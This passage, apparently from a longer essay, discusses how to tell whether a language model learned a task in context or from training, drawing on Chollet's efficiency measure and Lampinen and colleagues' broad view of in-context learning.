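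Those who deny that there is a real distinction can reply that lists and generating rules are only the ends of a scale. A network that has to store many tasks in limited space will use whatever the tasks have in common, and the more it does so, the more its list resembles a rule. Removing a task from the training data can also have a partial effect. If accuracy on that task fell from 90% to 70%, the model would have relied on both a list and a rule. The distinction is then a matter of degree, but one can measure the degree, at least in small models.

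### Measuring how much a model learned

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the ARC puzzles, François Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it gains new skills, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had, rather than by its skill alone. Suppose two models encode new words equally well after ten examples of a letter cipher. If the first had practised on a million ciphers and the second had never seen one, the second would score much higher on Chollet's measure.

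The measure doesn't require a task to be completely new, which helps when training data covers almost everything. But it still requires an estimate of what the system knew and had practised, so it doesn't avoid the problem of coverage. The result also depends on what counts as experience. A language model that picks up a task from five examples is an extremely efficient learner if only the prompt counts, but if pretraining counts too, it needed trillions of words. The first calculation treats everything in the weights as built in, and the second treats it as practice. People often disagree about whether in-context learning is impressive because they count experience differently.

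Lampinen and colleagues widen the idea of in-context learning to include any case where earlier material helps a model predict later material more than knowing the position in the sequence would. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a model has to work out from context that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. They see this as related to learning from examples but more limited, since the context links an object to a property and the model has to use that link.

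Lampinen and colleagues describe a spectrum from remembering a single item to learning complex tasks, and in their view the useful question is how far a given ability generalises. They distinguish whether a model can learn something new, whether it can learn the same thing from different kinds of material, such as instructions or examples, and whether it can apply what it learned in new ways. For instance, a model that has learned a function on whole numbers might apply it to fractions or, by analogy, to letters, underground stations or presidents. They found that a model could do this in simple cases. Another test would be to ask the model to write code for the function.

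They accept that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that if a prompt contains a truly new definition and the model uses it to answer later questions correctly, most people would agree that the model has learned something. They consider using context to work out what a pronoun refers to only a small step further, "as long as the entities are novel". But this condition brings back the coverage problem, because someone still has to show that the definition or the entities are new. Novelty is easiest to show for arbitrary content, such as an invented name, and hardest to show for a kind of rule.

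Testing for the third kind of generalisation doesn't require knowing the training data, but it also doesn't reveal where an ability came from. A model that had stored "add two" during pretraining might apply it to underground stations more easily than a model that had just worked it out from the prompt. Flexible use shows that a model understands a task well by the end of the prompt. To find out whether that understanding came from the prompt, a researcher would still need to compare the model with one that had never trained on the task.

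Lampinen and colleagues also question the boundary between training and prompting. Some recent systems update their weights while they work on a problem, and a system that learned continuously from a single stream of data would have no clear point at which training ended and the prompt began. The question of whether it had a task "before the prompt" would then have no definite answer. Most current models do have a clear end to training, though, and they use different mechanisms before and after it. As Lampinen and colleagues note, transformers generalise differently from what they learn in context and what they learn in their weights, so for these models it still matters whether a task came from the context or the weights.
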